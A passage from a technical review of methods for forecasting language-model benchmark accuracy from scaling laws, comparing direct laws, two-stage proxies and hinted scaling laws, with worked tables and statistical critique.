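| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
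| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The direct sigmoid has a slightly lower average error than validation loss, but validation loss is more accurate on six of the ten benchmarks. The token-level proxies do best on average and on five individual benchmarks.

Patel and colleagues describe their proxies as comparable even where another method forecasts more accurately. That is hard to accept for ARC-Easy, where the proxy forecast was off by 4.9 points and the validation-loss forecast by 0.1, or for OpenBookQA, where the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points and the sigmoid forecast by less than 0.1. However, each number comes from one final checkpoint, so chance strongly affects the comparison. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, which alone gives a score a standard error of about 2 points.

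The proxies also had an advantage because the team could pick one of 80 for each benchmark, based on how well each extrapolated within the early checkpoints. There was only one version each of validation loss and training steps. This selection is legitimate for forecasting because it doesn't use the final score, but some of the improvement may come from having more options. A developer could also try several validation datasets or direct formulas.

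The description suggests that the team used the loss and proxy values measured at the final checkpoint as inputs to the curves. If so, the test covers only the link function, since someone forecasting from the first 80,000 steps would have to predict those values too. The direct sigmoid would then have had the harder task, because its input was the number of training steps, which is known in advance, rather than a measurement from the final checkpoint.

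In a separate experiment on six harder reasoning benchmarks, the team extrapolated the proxies themselves. Power laws fitted to checkpoints from the first 350,000 steps predicted the proxies at about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range over training. This is encouraging for a first stage, but the extrapolation was shorter and the benchmarks were different, so the two experiments together don't test a complete two-stage forecast.

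Patel and colleagues cite the Apple law, a power law for log accuracy, but their direct method uses an older sigmoid. Their results therefore don't show how the Apple law would have performed over the same distance.

They also do not show how well any of these methods would predict a larger model. During a single training run, the number of parameters stays fixed while the number of tokens grows. The term A/N^α in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is therefore constant, and the loss levels off at E + A/N^α, a floor that depends on model size. A developer planning a larger model needs to know how much lower its floor will be, but the checkpoints of a single run contain no information about that.

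## What a close fit over many runs does and does not show

A developer whose curve passes close to several dozen training runs might draw any of four conclusions from it. Each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The curve summarises these runs | Small errors on the runs, with no pattern in them |
| The curve predicts slightly larger runs | Accurate forecasts of held-out runs about that much larger |
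| The curve predicts far larger runs | Accurate forecasts over a similar distance, or runs that already show where the score levels off |
| The curve reveals how models learn | A mechanism that leads to this curve and not to its rivals, and that also predicts something else, such as which questions a model learns first |

A pattern in the errors matters even when every error is small. If the curve is slightly too high at both ends and too low in the middle, it has the wrong shape, and the mismatch will grow outside the range of the data.

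Krajewski and colleagues have good evidence that the direct law fits their runs and predicts slightly larger ones. In the main test, the largest held-out run used only 6.5 times as much compute as the largest fitted run. When the law was fitted with lower compute cut-offs, some forecasts were for budgets several hundred times larger than those in the fit, and its average error stayed fairly low on most benchmarks. That is some evidence for longer extrapolations, although each average also includes many shorter ones. No run used more than 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs, so the study can't show whether the law holds at larger budgets.

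They suggest that a mixture of easy and hard questions, or some process by which errors decay, might explain the law, but they don't claim to have found the mechanism. A good fit couldn't show which explanation is right, because different processes can produce the same formula. The direct law with a ceiling, for example, also follows from a power law for loss combined with an exponential link. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise says that power laws in general summarise a regime without identifying its cause.

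### Two forecasts for Winogrande

A held-out test sometimes provides little evidence about the far end of a curve. On Winogrande, where a model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence, the basic direct law has a held-out MAE of 0.0119 and the version with a fitted ceiling has 0.0122. The difference is 0.03 percentage points, or less than half a question on the usual 1,267-question test.

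At 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 265 times the largest Apple budget, the basic law and the version with a ceiling give different forecasts. With the constants fitted to all the runs, −ln Q' is 0.177 and Q' is 0.84, so the basic law predicts an accuracy of about 92%. The other version has a ceiling of 0.776, but the paper doesn't state whether this limits raw accuracy or the chance-corrected score. If it limits the chance-corrected score, which is more plausible, raw accuracy can't exceed 88.8%. If it limits raw accuracy, the largest Apple model, at about 77%, has almost reached it. Under either reading, the ceiling rules out an accuracy of 92%.

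The paper doesn't give the other constants for the ceiling version, so the table uses an illustrative curve that has a chance-corrected ceiling of 0.776 and matches the basic law at 3 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The last column gives values from a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with the basic law's slope at the cut-off.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Basic law | Curve with ceiling | Straight line |
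|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 62.2% | 62.4% | 62.0% |
| 6 × 10²¹ (cut-off) | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| 3.77 × 10²² (largest run) | 76.8% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| 10²³ | 80.3% | 78.4% | 81.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 87.1% | 82.9% | 90.7% |
| 10²⁵ | 91.9% | 85.6% | 100.2% |

At the largest budget tested, the three forecasts are within 1.4 points of each other. At 10²⁵ FLOPs they are almost 15 points apart, and the BNSL the team fitted to its runs gives an even lower value because it levels off at 79.3%.

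The team considers the ceiling of 0.776 unlikely to be correct, and that seems right, because Winogrande doesn't have that many faulty questions. But the held-out errors give no reason to reject the ceiling.

### Why more runs do not settle it

Adding runs reduces the effect of noise, but being able to distinguish between two curves depends mainly on the range of compute and accuracy that the runs cover.

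On Winogrande, the fitted law reaches 55%, the lowest score the team kept, at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That leaves about 20 runs below the compute cut-off, with accuracies from roughly 55% to 69%. The law is steepest at 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and only two of these runs used more compute than that. Almost all the data therefore come from the part of the curve where gains are still growing, not the part where they shrink and a ceiling becomes visible.

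Within the fitted range, the basic law and the illustrative ceiling curve differ by at most about a quarter of a point. If each run's score has random noise of 1 point, a developer would need about 64 runs at a single budget to reduce the standard error to an eighth of a point, and even then the gap would be only two standard errors. At 10²⁴ FLOPs the gap is more than 4 points, so one run there would distinguish the curves far better than those 64.

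In statistical terms, the runs don't identify the ceiling. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that several sets of constants can have the same fitting error, in which case the optimizer, the program that searches for the best fit, determines which set the researcher gets. The fitted ceiling may depend on where the search started.

*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows the same problem in toy systems that discover rules about arithmetic, logic and lists. On short records of their progress, which ended before the bend in the curve, a plain power law extrapolated best, and the constant that controls saturation was indistinguishable from zero (−0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.022, for the arithmetic system). On records of at least 200 rounds, the saturating curve did better in all five cases.

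### A high R-squared is easy to get

Researchers often report R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. When accuracy rises steadily from 35% to 70%, almost any rising curve accounts for most of that variation, so R-squared is high even if the curve has the wrong shape.

For example, we can fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the direct law's own ARC-Easy values at eight evenly spaced budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The line has an R-squared of 0.998, but it predicts an accuracy of 106% at 10²⁵ FLOPs.

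R-squared also predicted forecast accuracy poorly in the Apple comparison. The two-stage method with a logistic link had an average R-squared of 0.974, close to the direct law's 0.986, but its held-out relative error was about three times the direct law's. The BNSL had the highest R-squared, 0.993, but forecast less accurately than the direct law.

### Which runs and benchmarks count

The direct law's filter at 5 points above chance removes noisy scores, but near the limit it keeps scores that noise has raised and drops those that noise has lowered. Suppose a model would average exactly 55% on Winogrande, with random noise of 1 point. It stays in the fit only if it scores 55% or above, and such scores average about 55.8%. The filter thus raises the lower end of the curve, which makes the fitted slope too shallow and the forecast for a large model too low. The bias is probably small here because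 it affects only the runs nearest the limit. Filtering by compute instead of accuracy would avoid it.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how predictable accuracy looks. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks on which average scores rise smoothly, and they warn that scores on tests combining many kinds of task can jump or even fall with scale. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Success on these twelve benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that accuracy on other benchmarks can be predicted.

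Even within one benchmark, some subjects can track the overall score much more closely than others. In the Apple data, accuracy on MMLU's sociology questions accounts for 99% of the variation in the overall MMLU score, while accuracy on its professional law questions accounts for none.

### Noise and missing intervals

Two models trained with the same recipe and compute can still score differently, because the random seed changes their starting weights or the order of the training text. Scores also fluctuate during a single run. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) reports frequent fluctuations in overall scores and on individual questions. The three repeats of the largest Apple model give some information about this noise at one compute budget, but the noise could be larger for small models.

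The limited number of questions adds a separate error, about 1.2 points on Winogrande at 75% accuracy. Training the model again doesn't reduce this error, because every model answers the same questions. Models largely share the error, so it matters less for forecasting a score on that test than for judging how good a model is at that kind of question in general.

A prediction interval would combine such uncertainties, but Krajewski and colleagues leave intervals to future work. For the direct law, the uncertainty of the fitted line is easy to estimate because the law is a straight line in ln(−ln Q') and ln C. With u for ln C, the standard error at a new budget u* is

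σ × √(1/n + (u* − ū)²/S)

Here σ is the noise in a single run on the log-log scale, n is the number of runs, ū is the average of their u values, and S is the sum of the squared distances of those values from ū. The second term grows with the distance from the data, so a longer extrapolation has a wider interval. S grows with both the number of runs and their spread.

If the Winogrande fit used 20 evenly spaced runs from 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, each with noise of 1 point, σ would be about 0.06. The standard error at 10²⁵ FLOPs would then be 1.9σ, or about 0.8 points of accuracy, and a 95% interval for the curve would run from 90% to 94%.

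The interval is narrow, but it excludes both the illustrative ceiling curve, at 86%, and the BNSL, at 79%. The calculation assumes that the direct law has the right shape. Four times as many runs would halve the interval's width without making that assumption any safer. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise gives intervals for loss that assume the power law holds and its floor is known. Estimating the floor adds more uncertainty.

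*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) produced 95% intervals for scores on two public leaderboards, and nearly all contained the observed score. The intervals were narrow except on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning in several steps. The width came mainly from real variation between models, so fitting on more data would not have narrowed the intervals much. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), intervals meant to contain 80% of future accuracies contained 74.6% with one neural forecasting model and 77.6% with another, so they were slightly too narrow.

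### Extrapolating from very small models

Lourie and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on how far forecasts from small experiments can extrapolate. They fitted a loss law to models of up to 34 million parameters, and it predicted the best loss at 268 million with a root-mean-square error of about 0.0045 bits per character. Because they scaled tokens along with parameters, this is an extrapolation of roughly 64 times in compute, about ten times further than in the Apple team's main test.

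This worked only because they tuned each model size thoroughly, trying random combinations of the learning rate, batch size and other settings. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were also harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

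Adding more model sizes would not have removed this problem. Random noise can raise or lower a loss, but poor tuning only raises it, and does so most for the smallest models, so the fitted curve falls too steeply.

The team also repeated the fit with separate samples of runs at the same four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Since a loss curve approaches its irreducible loss as compute grows, the long-range forecasts varied too.

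Lourie and colleagues compared placing normalization, an operation that rescales the values inside a network, before each block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). When they fitted each design with its own irreducible loss, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond any they had trained, but when both designs shared one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. The runs were compatible with both predictions, much as the Apple runs are compatible with different ceilings on Winogrande. The team chose pre-norm because it was better at sizes close to those they had trained and easier to tune.

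They also worked out which runs influence a forecast most. Suppose a developer fits a straight line on logarithmic axes to four equally spaced sizes and predicts one step further. With y₁ to y₄ for the results from smallest to largest, the forecast is

y₄ + ½ y₃ − ½ y₁

An error in the largest model's result, y₄, carries over in full to the forecast, while the second-smallest model's result has no effect on it. For a forecast two steps beyond the data, the weight on y₄ rises to 1.3. The same weights apply to the basic direct law, where y is ln(−ln Q').

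Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many similar ones. Placing half the runs at each end of the range estimates the slope about as precisely as spreading nearly three times as many runs evenly across it. However, a straight line always fits two groups of runs, so detecting a bend requires a third size. In their normalization study, they fitted the law to two sizes and checked it on a third.

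### Designing a sound test

A developer should choose the formula, the filter and the cut-off before looking at the held-out scores. Krajewski and colleagues used a looser filter for the BNSL partly because it improved extrapolation, so they judged the method on scores that had also influenced its design. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by using their validation group for such choices, including whether to leave out the two shortest training lengths.

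Several cut-offs are better than one, as long as the developer reports all of them. The held-out runs should also differ from the fitted ones in the same way the planned run will. For the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, the Apple team held out every run at 160 tokens per parameter as well as all the largest runs. The average error of 0.018 therefore also covers forecasts at a higher ratio than any in the fit, although all the runs at that ratio were fairly small.

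Every comparison needs a simple baseline. On Winogrande, the direct law's error is 1.2 points, clearly better than the error of about 4.7 points from assuming no improvement after the cut-off. A straight line through the last few runs would be a tougher baseline. The table above shows that such a line could stay within half a point of the direct law over the whole held-out range, so beating the no-improvement forecast isn't evidence for the law's particular shape.

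The bootstrap is a convenient way to measure uncertainty. The developer resamples the existing runs thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result for each sample. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) did this 10,000 times for the held-out errors of four laws, using the same samples for all four. This would be a good way to check whether the difference between 0.0119 and 0.0122 could be due to chance. For the Apple runs, the developer should draw all the runs at a compute budget together, because three of the ten held-out runs share a budget.

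That procedure treats the fitted curves as fixed, so it leaves out their uncertainty. Resampling the fitted runs and refitting the curves would include that uncertainty, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that the resulting interval is still too narrow for a new run. The interval reflects how much the curves could move, but not how much individual runs scatter around them.

The paper recommends conformal prediction instead, which builds the interval from the errors of earlier forecasts. Those forecasts must extrapolate in the same direction as the new one. The method needs more held-out runs than most studies have. With ten past errors, a 90% interval has to extend as far as the largest of them, and a 95% interval needs at least 19 errors. None of these methods can detect a bend that lies beyond all the runs.

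### When a short forecast is enough

Many developers don't need to forecast accuracy at 10²⁵ FLOPs. Someone planning a run five times larger than their last one needs a forecast only up to that size, and the direct law's average error of about 2 points may be small enough for them to decide whether the run is worthwhile. Krajewski and colleagues claim little more than this in the abstract of their published version.

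A simple curve can also be the best tool for such a forecast. *Skaling* (2026) tested laws for predicting loss on 112 high-compute held-out runs. Near the best token-to-parameter ratio, a plain power law fitted at a single ratio had an average relative error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for the best law covering all ratios. A developer can't use the single-ratio law to choose a ratio, but doesn't need to if the ratio is already chosen.

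How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. If two training recipes differ by 1 point, a forecast with a 2-point error won't reliably pick the better one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a logistic scaling law picked the better of two training runs only 63.7% of the time, while the neural forecasting model did so 76.6% of the time.

A developer can also reach a distant budget in stages, refitting the curve after each new run. Three steps, each multiplying compute by 6.5, would lead from the largest Apple run to 10²⁵ FLOPs. The two intermediate runs would together use about 18% as much compute as the final one, and the second, at about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, would be large enough to show whether Winogrande accuracy was levelling off. That result would come too late for a developer who has to order the hardware for the final run today.

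## Benchmarks on which small models score no better than chance

The Winogrande runs were not enough to determine the accuracy ceiling, but their scores did rise with compute. On a harder benchmark, every model a developer can afford to train may score at chance, which leaves no trend to fit with a direct power law.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with generated answers, and the developer can train models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs. The table shows two direct power laws that predict the same accuracy at that compute but have different exponents.

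| Training compute (FLOPs) | Slow rise (α = 0.15) | Late, sharp rise (α = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.06% | 0.0002% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10²¹ | 2.3% | 12% |
| 10²² | 7% | 43% |
| 10²³ | 15% | 72% |

At 10²⁰ FLOPs, both laws predict about 5 right answers, and 3 or 7 would not be surprising. At 10¹⁹, the slow law predicts an average of 0.6 right answers, so a model would get none right more than half the time, as it would under the sharp law. The developer can't tell the two laws apart from these scores, yet the laws' forecasts for 10²³ FLOPs differ by more than 50 points. Krajewski and colleagues' filter, set at 5 points above chance, would leave no runs to fit.

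Giving models more attempts at each question can help distinguish the two laws. With 100 attempts per question, a model at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would produce about 56 correct answers under the slow law and probably none under the sharp one. However, some rare successes are lucky guesses rather than evidence of ability.

Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a chance-corrected score of 0.5% corresponds to an accuracy of 25.4%. The developer would need more than 50,000 questions for that accuracy to be two standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing.

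### Probability given to the wrong answers

A model's probability for the right answer can improve steadily while its accuracy doesn't. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation behind a multiple-choice score for each question:

1. The model gives the right answer a log-likelihood, as one of all the texts it could produce.
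2. Exponentiating this gives the answer's probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the options gives the right answer's share among them.
4. The model gets the question right if no other option has a larger share.

They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and measured how strongly each quantity correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. The second step keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't affect rank correlations. After the third step, that share fell to 40%, and the fourth step reduced the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The correlations were in the expected order in at least 82.4% of the combinations they checked with the Pearson correlation, and in at least 85.6% and 90.4% with two rank correlations.

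The third and fourth steps take the wrong answers' probabilities into account. A model that gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the other three answers have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has all the remaining 0.6. A model can even start getting a question wrong as its loss on the right answer falls. Suppose the right answer's probability doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 while a wrong answer's rises from 0.0005 to 0.003. The loss on the right answer falls from 6.9 to 6.2, but the wrong answer is now more probable.

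The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, presumably because larger models give less probability to text that couldn't be an answer. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, but leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, did not restore the correlation with compute, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

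Scoring each question as 0 or 1 causes part of the drop at the last step. Even if all models below some compute threshold got a question wrong and all models above it got it right, the rank correlation would be at most about 0.87. It would exceed 0.75 only if that threshold fell within the middle half of the models. The earlier drop from 90% to 40% is better evidence, because both quantities are continuous.

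The team also argues that these fluctuations don't average out over a benchmark. But the direct law's small errors on the Apple multiple-choice benchmarks suggest that they often do, at least for short forecasts from models that score above chance.

A direct law doesn't need to model the wrong answers separately, because accuracy already reflects their effect. But if the small models all score at chance, there is no trend to fit. A two-stage forecast can still predict the likelihood of the right answer, but its link function assumes that the likelihoods of the wrong answers will keep changing in the same way. Including those likelihoods in the proxy makes the proxy harder to predict, as Bhagia and colleagues found with their cross-entropy over all options.

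### Tasks that need a low enough loss

On a test like GSM8K, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, so wrong options can't explain flat scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that scores on some tasks stay at chance until the next-token loss falls below a threshold. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks.

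On eight tasks, including TriviaQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande, scores improved from the start. On the other four, MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, scored close to chance on the same four tasks, so a developer who had only those models could not have located the threshold.

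With η for the threshold, Du and colleagues describe such a task by

Q' = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Combining their formula with the loss curve L = E + k/C^γ gives the compute at which scores leave chance:

C = (k / (η − E))^(1/γ)

This budget is very sensitive to the threshold. If E is 1.84 and γ is 0.18, lowering the threshold from 2.20 to 2.15 multiplies the predicted budget by 2.3.

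On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the right answer also stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, so the threshold doesn't come just from scoring answers as right or wrong. The Brier score improved before that, but was no better than the 0.75 from giving all four options equal probability.

The evidence for a true threshold is weaker for GSM8K. The Apple team's direct law has no threshold, but it predicts GSM8K accuracy so close to zero for small models that the curve would also look flat. Question format may matter too. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU accuracy from small models when they scored the text of each answer, but not when the model had to choose a letter.

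If there is a true threshold, adding runs that haven't reached it doesn't help a direct forecast. A developer using a two-stage method can still predict when the loss will reach the threshold, but only if they know its value. They can't reuse the value of 2.2 from Du and colleagues, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

Models of different sizes fell on the same curve from loss to accuracy, so researchers could in principle train a small model on a lot of text to find the loss at which a larger one starts to score above chance. This takes a lot of compute, since training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens requires 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs.

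### Making the benchmark easier

In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford give small models enough help with each problem to score above chance. They vary the amount of help, measured by a hint level H, and use the results to forecast a larger model's score on the unchanged benchmark, where H = 0.

They tried three kinds of hint. Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, with H as the fraction shown. Masking puts in the full solution with a randomly chosen fraction, 1 − H, of its words hidden. In both of these, they remove the final answer so that the model can't copy it.

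The third, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which determines the token's probability. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's logits and picks the next token from the combined scores. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the small model gives the right one a probability of 20% while the teacher gives it 90%. At the standard sampling temperature of 1, the combined probability is 43% when H is 0.5 and 69% when H is 1.

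Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. A hint therefore acts somewhat like extra training compute. The team describes both effects with one formula:

Q(C, H) = max(F, Q_low + (Q_top − Q_low) / (1 + e^(−z)))

z = a × log₁₀ C + b × H + c

F is a floor that lets accuracy stay flat for weak models. Q_low and Q_top are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and a, b and c determine how accuracy depends on compute and hints. If a is 2 and b is 4, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect on z as multiplying compute by ten. The team fits all six constants to the small models' results at every hint level, then sets H to 0 and C to the larger budget.

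The formula assumes that this exchange rate between hints and compute is constant above the floor, which is only roughly true. For the Delphi models, described next, the deviations were largest near the floor, where small models score without hints.

### Forecasts for the Delphi ladder

The longest test used Delphi, a ladder of models that the Marin team trained with one recipe. The version tested has twelve compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, and models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. The Stanford team added two of the budgets and trained extra models so that every budget except the largest had three random seeds. They tested the models on the first 256 GSM8K problems, with 64 attempts per problem and seed without hints and 32 at each of the other hint levels.

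Without hints, every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. When shown the solution with half its words masked, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Truncated solutions helped less, and models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% even when they saw everything but the answer.

The largest model scored 25.9% without hints. A joint law with logit mixing, fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, predicted this score to within 3 points, even though the largest model used a thousand times that compute. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. When the sigmoid was fitted to only the three smallest budgets, its forecast was too high. When all the scores are near zero, small differences between them can make the forecast too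 high or too low.

The low forecasts came from a standard sigmoid. Krajewski and colleagues' direct law would probably have forecast too low as well, because it can predict even lower scores. For example, if models score 1% at 10²¹ FLOPs and 5% at 10²², the direct law predicts 14% at 10²³, while a sigmoid from 0 to 1 predicts about 22%.

Over nine fits that used different numbers of small models, logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the largest fitted model had used only 0.03% of the target's compute. Without the extra seeds, with only the original model at each budget, the average error was 10.2 points. There was only one model at 10²³ FLOPs, so it isn't clear how much of the 3.3-point error came from random variation in that run.

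The team also tested truncation and masking on four model families trained further after pretraining. They forecast scores for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many subjects. For these families, C was the logarithm of the parameter count. The median error across families and benchmarks, including Delphi, fell from 21 points with the standard sigmoid to 4.3 with hints. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts beat the standard sigmoid in 17 of 19 tests.

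The standard sigmoid failed worst on Qwen2.5, where it was fitted to two small models. It predicted almost 100% for the largest model, which scored about 12%, while the average hinted forecast was only 3 points off. Averaging mattered on Delphi because, at more than ten times the compute, masking alone predicted scores that were much too low and truncation alone predicted scores that were much too high. These errors may not cancel on another benchmark. Delphi was also the only one of the five families designed as a scaling ladder with a single data recipe, so there is much less evidence for long forecasts across training compute than one would expect from the number of tests.

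### Two-stage forecasts on the same models

Will Held and the Marin team had already used Delphi for a two-stage forecast. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a preregistered forecast predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the model's training run. That model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens.

The Delphi forecasts of MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores had two stages. The first predicted a smoother measure from compute. For multiple choice, this was the log-probability of the answer options. For generated answers, it was bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of a reference solution's probability, divided by the solution's length in bytes. The second stage converted the smoother measure to a benchmark score, using a sigmoid fitted to models from outside Delphi, such as Llama and Qwen. The smoother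 measures were necessary because accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even as the underlying probabilities improve. Patel gives a similar reason for using token-level proxies.

Van Adrichem and colleagues rebuilt this method for GSM8K and compared it with hinting on the ten original compute budgets, with one seed each. Their formulas were

BPB = L_∞ + A / C^α

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁ × BPB + b₀)))

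where BPB is bits per byte. They first fitted both curves using only the small Delphi models. The forecast stayed close to zero at every budget and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The first curve had a trend to follow, but the second was still a sigmoid fitted to scores near zero, which is the same problem that a direct forecast has.

The team then added eleven external models to the second fit, as Held had done. These models had higher scores, so the sigmoid now fitted well. But when the team held out many of the larger Delphi models, the final forecasts were still poor because the first curve predicted those models' bits per byte too inaccurately. Held's error of 0.2% was for the model's overall loss, and forecasting overall loss accurately doesn't guarantee an equally good forecast of bits per byte on GSM8K solutions.

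The largest model was close to the steepest part of the sigmoid, where small errors in bits per byte have a large effect. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as bits per byte falls by 0.1. An error of 0.01 then changes a forecast of 25.9% by about 8 points, but a forecast of 2% by only about 1 point. A measure can therefore look accurate while the models are at chance and still give a bad forecast once the models start to improve.

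Van Adrichem and colleagues object that the method requires external models that already score higher than the planned model, which is unrealistic for a developer training beyond the best publicly available model. This requirement is a serious problem for a benchmark that no existing model can do. It matters less for a developer who is catching up, or for one like Meta that can use its own earlier models.

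Bits per byte was even less useful for the four post-trained families, because it didn't follow a clean curve as the models got larger. In three of the four, the fitted irreducible term was zero, its lowest allowed value.

### A hint has to distinguish between weak models

Making a test easier doesn't necessarily make it more informative. As a control, the Stanford team considered a hint that gives the model the correct answer with probability H. The hinted score is then

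Q(H) = H + (1 − H) × Q(0)

Two models that score zero without hints both score 50% when H is 0.5, even if one is closer to solving the problems than the other. The team proves that hints of this kind can't improve the best possible forecast, because the hinted scores can be calculated from the unhinted ones. Giving the models part of a worked solution can be more useful, since one model may be able to finish it while another can't.

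Extra attempts can also serve as a hint. The team set H to the base-2 logarithm of the number of attempts, so raising H by 1 doubled the number of attempts. This method generally forecast better than the standard sigmoid but worse than the average of truncation and masking.

Hints also helped to rank models that were almost indistinguishable. The team chose seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and used 4,096 attempts per problem to establish their order. Ranking the models from one hinted attempt per problem was about as accurate as ranking them from five unhinted attempts on AIME, or about six on HLE.

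Ranking the models by the likelihood of the reference solutions worked less well. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE, where a random ranking would average 0. As with generic loss, comparing models within one ladder might work better.

### What a developer needs for hints

Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with such solutions, but for AIME and HLE the team had to generate them with much stronger models, check the final answers and then remove those answers from the text. They used only 176 of the 2,500 HLE questions, partly because each needed a correct solution and a free-form answer. For problems that current models can't solve, people would have to write the solutions, and the forecast would cover only the problems they solved.

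Logit mixing also requires a teacher that is good at the benchmark, and the developer needs access to the logits of both the teacher and the small model. In the team's version, the two must share a tokenizer. For Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the reference solution in its prompt. Suitable outside teachers were harder to find for the post-trained families, so the team used the second-largest model in each family as the teacher.

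On Qwen2.5, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level because they were less confident in their own next tokens, which gave the teacher more influence on them. Rescaling the teacher's logits reduced the error for the largest model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the team chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

Logit mixing also requires many evaluations. On Delphi, the team used 29 hint levels, which required about 240,000 generated answers for each small model.

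## Why benchmarks give differently shaped curves

On most benchmarks, small models answer some of the questions and fail the rest. Write qᵢ(C) for the chance that a model trained with compute C answers question i correctly. The expected accuracy on n questions is

Q(C) = (q₁(C) + q₂(C) + … + qₙ(C)) / n

Each question has its own curve, and a forecast based on accuracy uses only the average of these curves. The shape of that average depends on which questions the benchmark contains.

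### An easy half and a hard half

Suppose half the questions on a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and all require generated answers, so the chance level is zero. With x for log₁₀ C, accuracy on each half follows a logistic curve:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − m)))

The midpoint m is 20 for the easy half and 24 for the hard half. The last two columns of the table give direct laws that pass through two of the benchmark's scores.

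| Training compute (FLOPs) | Easy half | Hard half | Whole benchmark | Direct law through 10²⁰ and 10²¹ | Direct law through 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 5% | 0% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| 10²⁰ | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 95% | 0% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| 10²² | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 10²³ | 100% | 5% | 52% | 81% | 65% |
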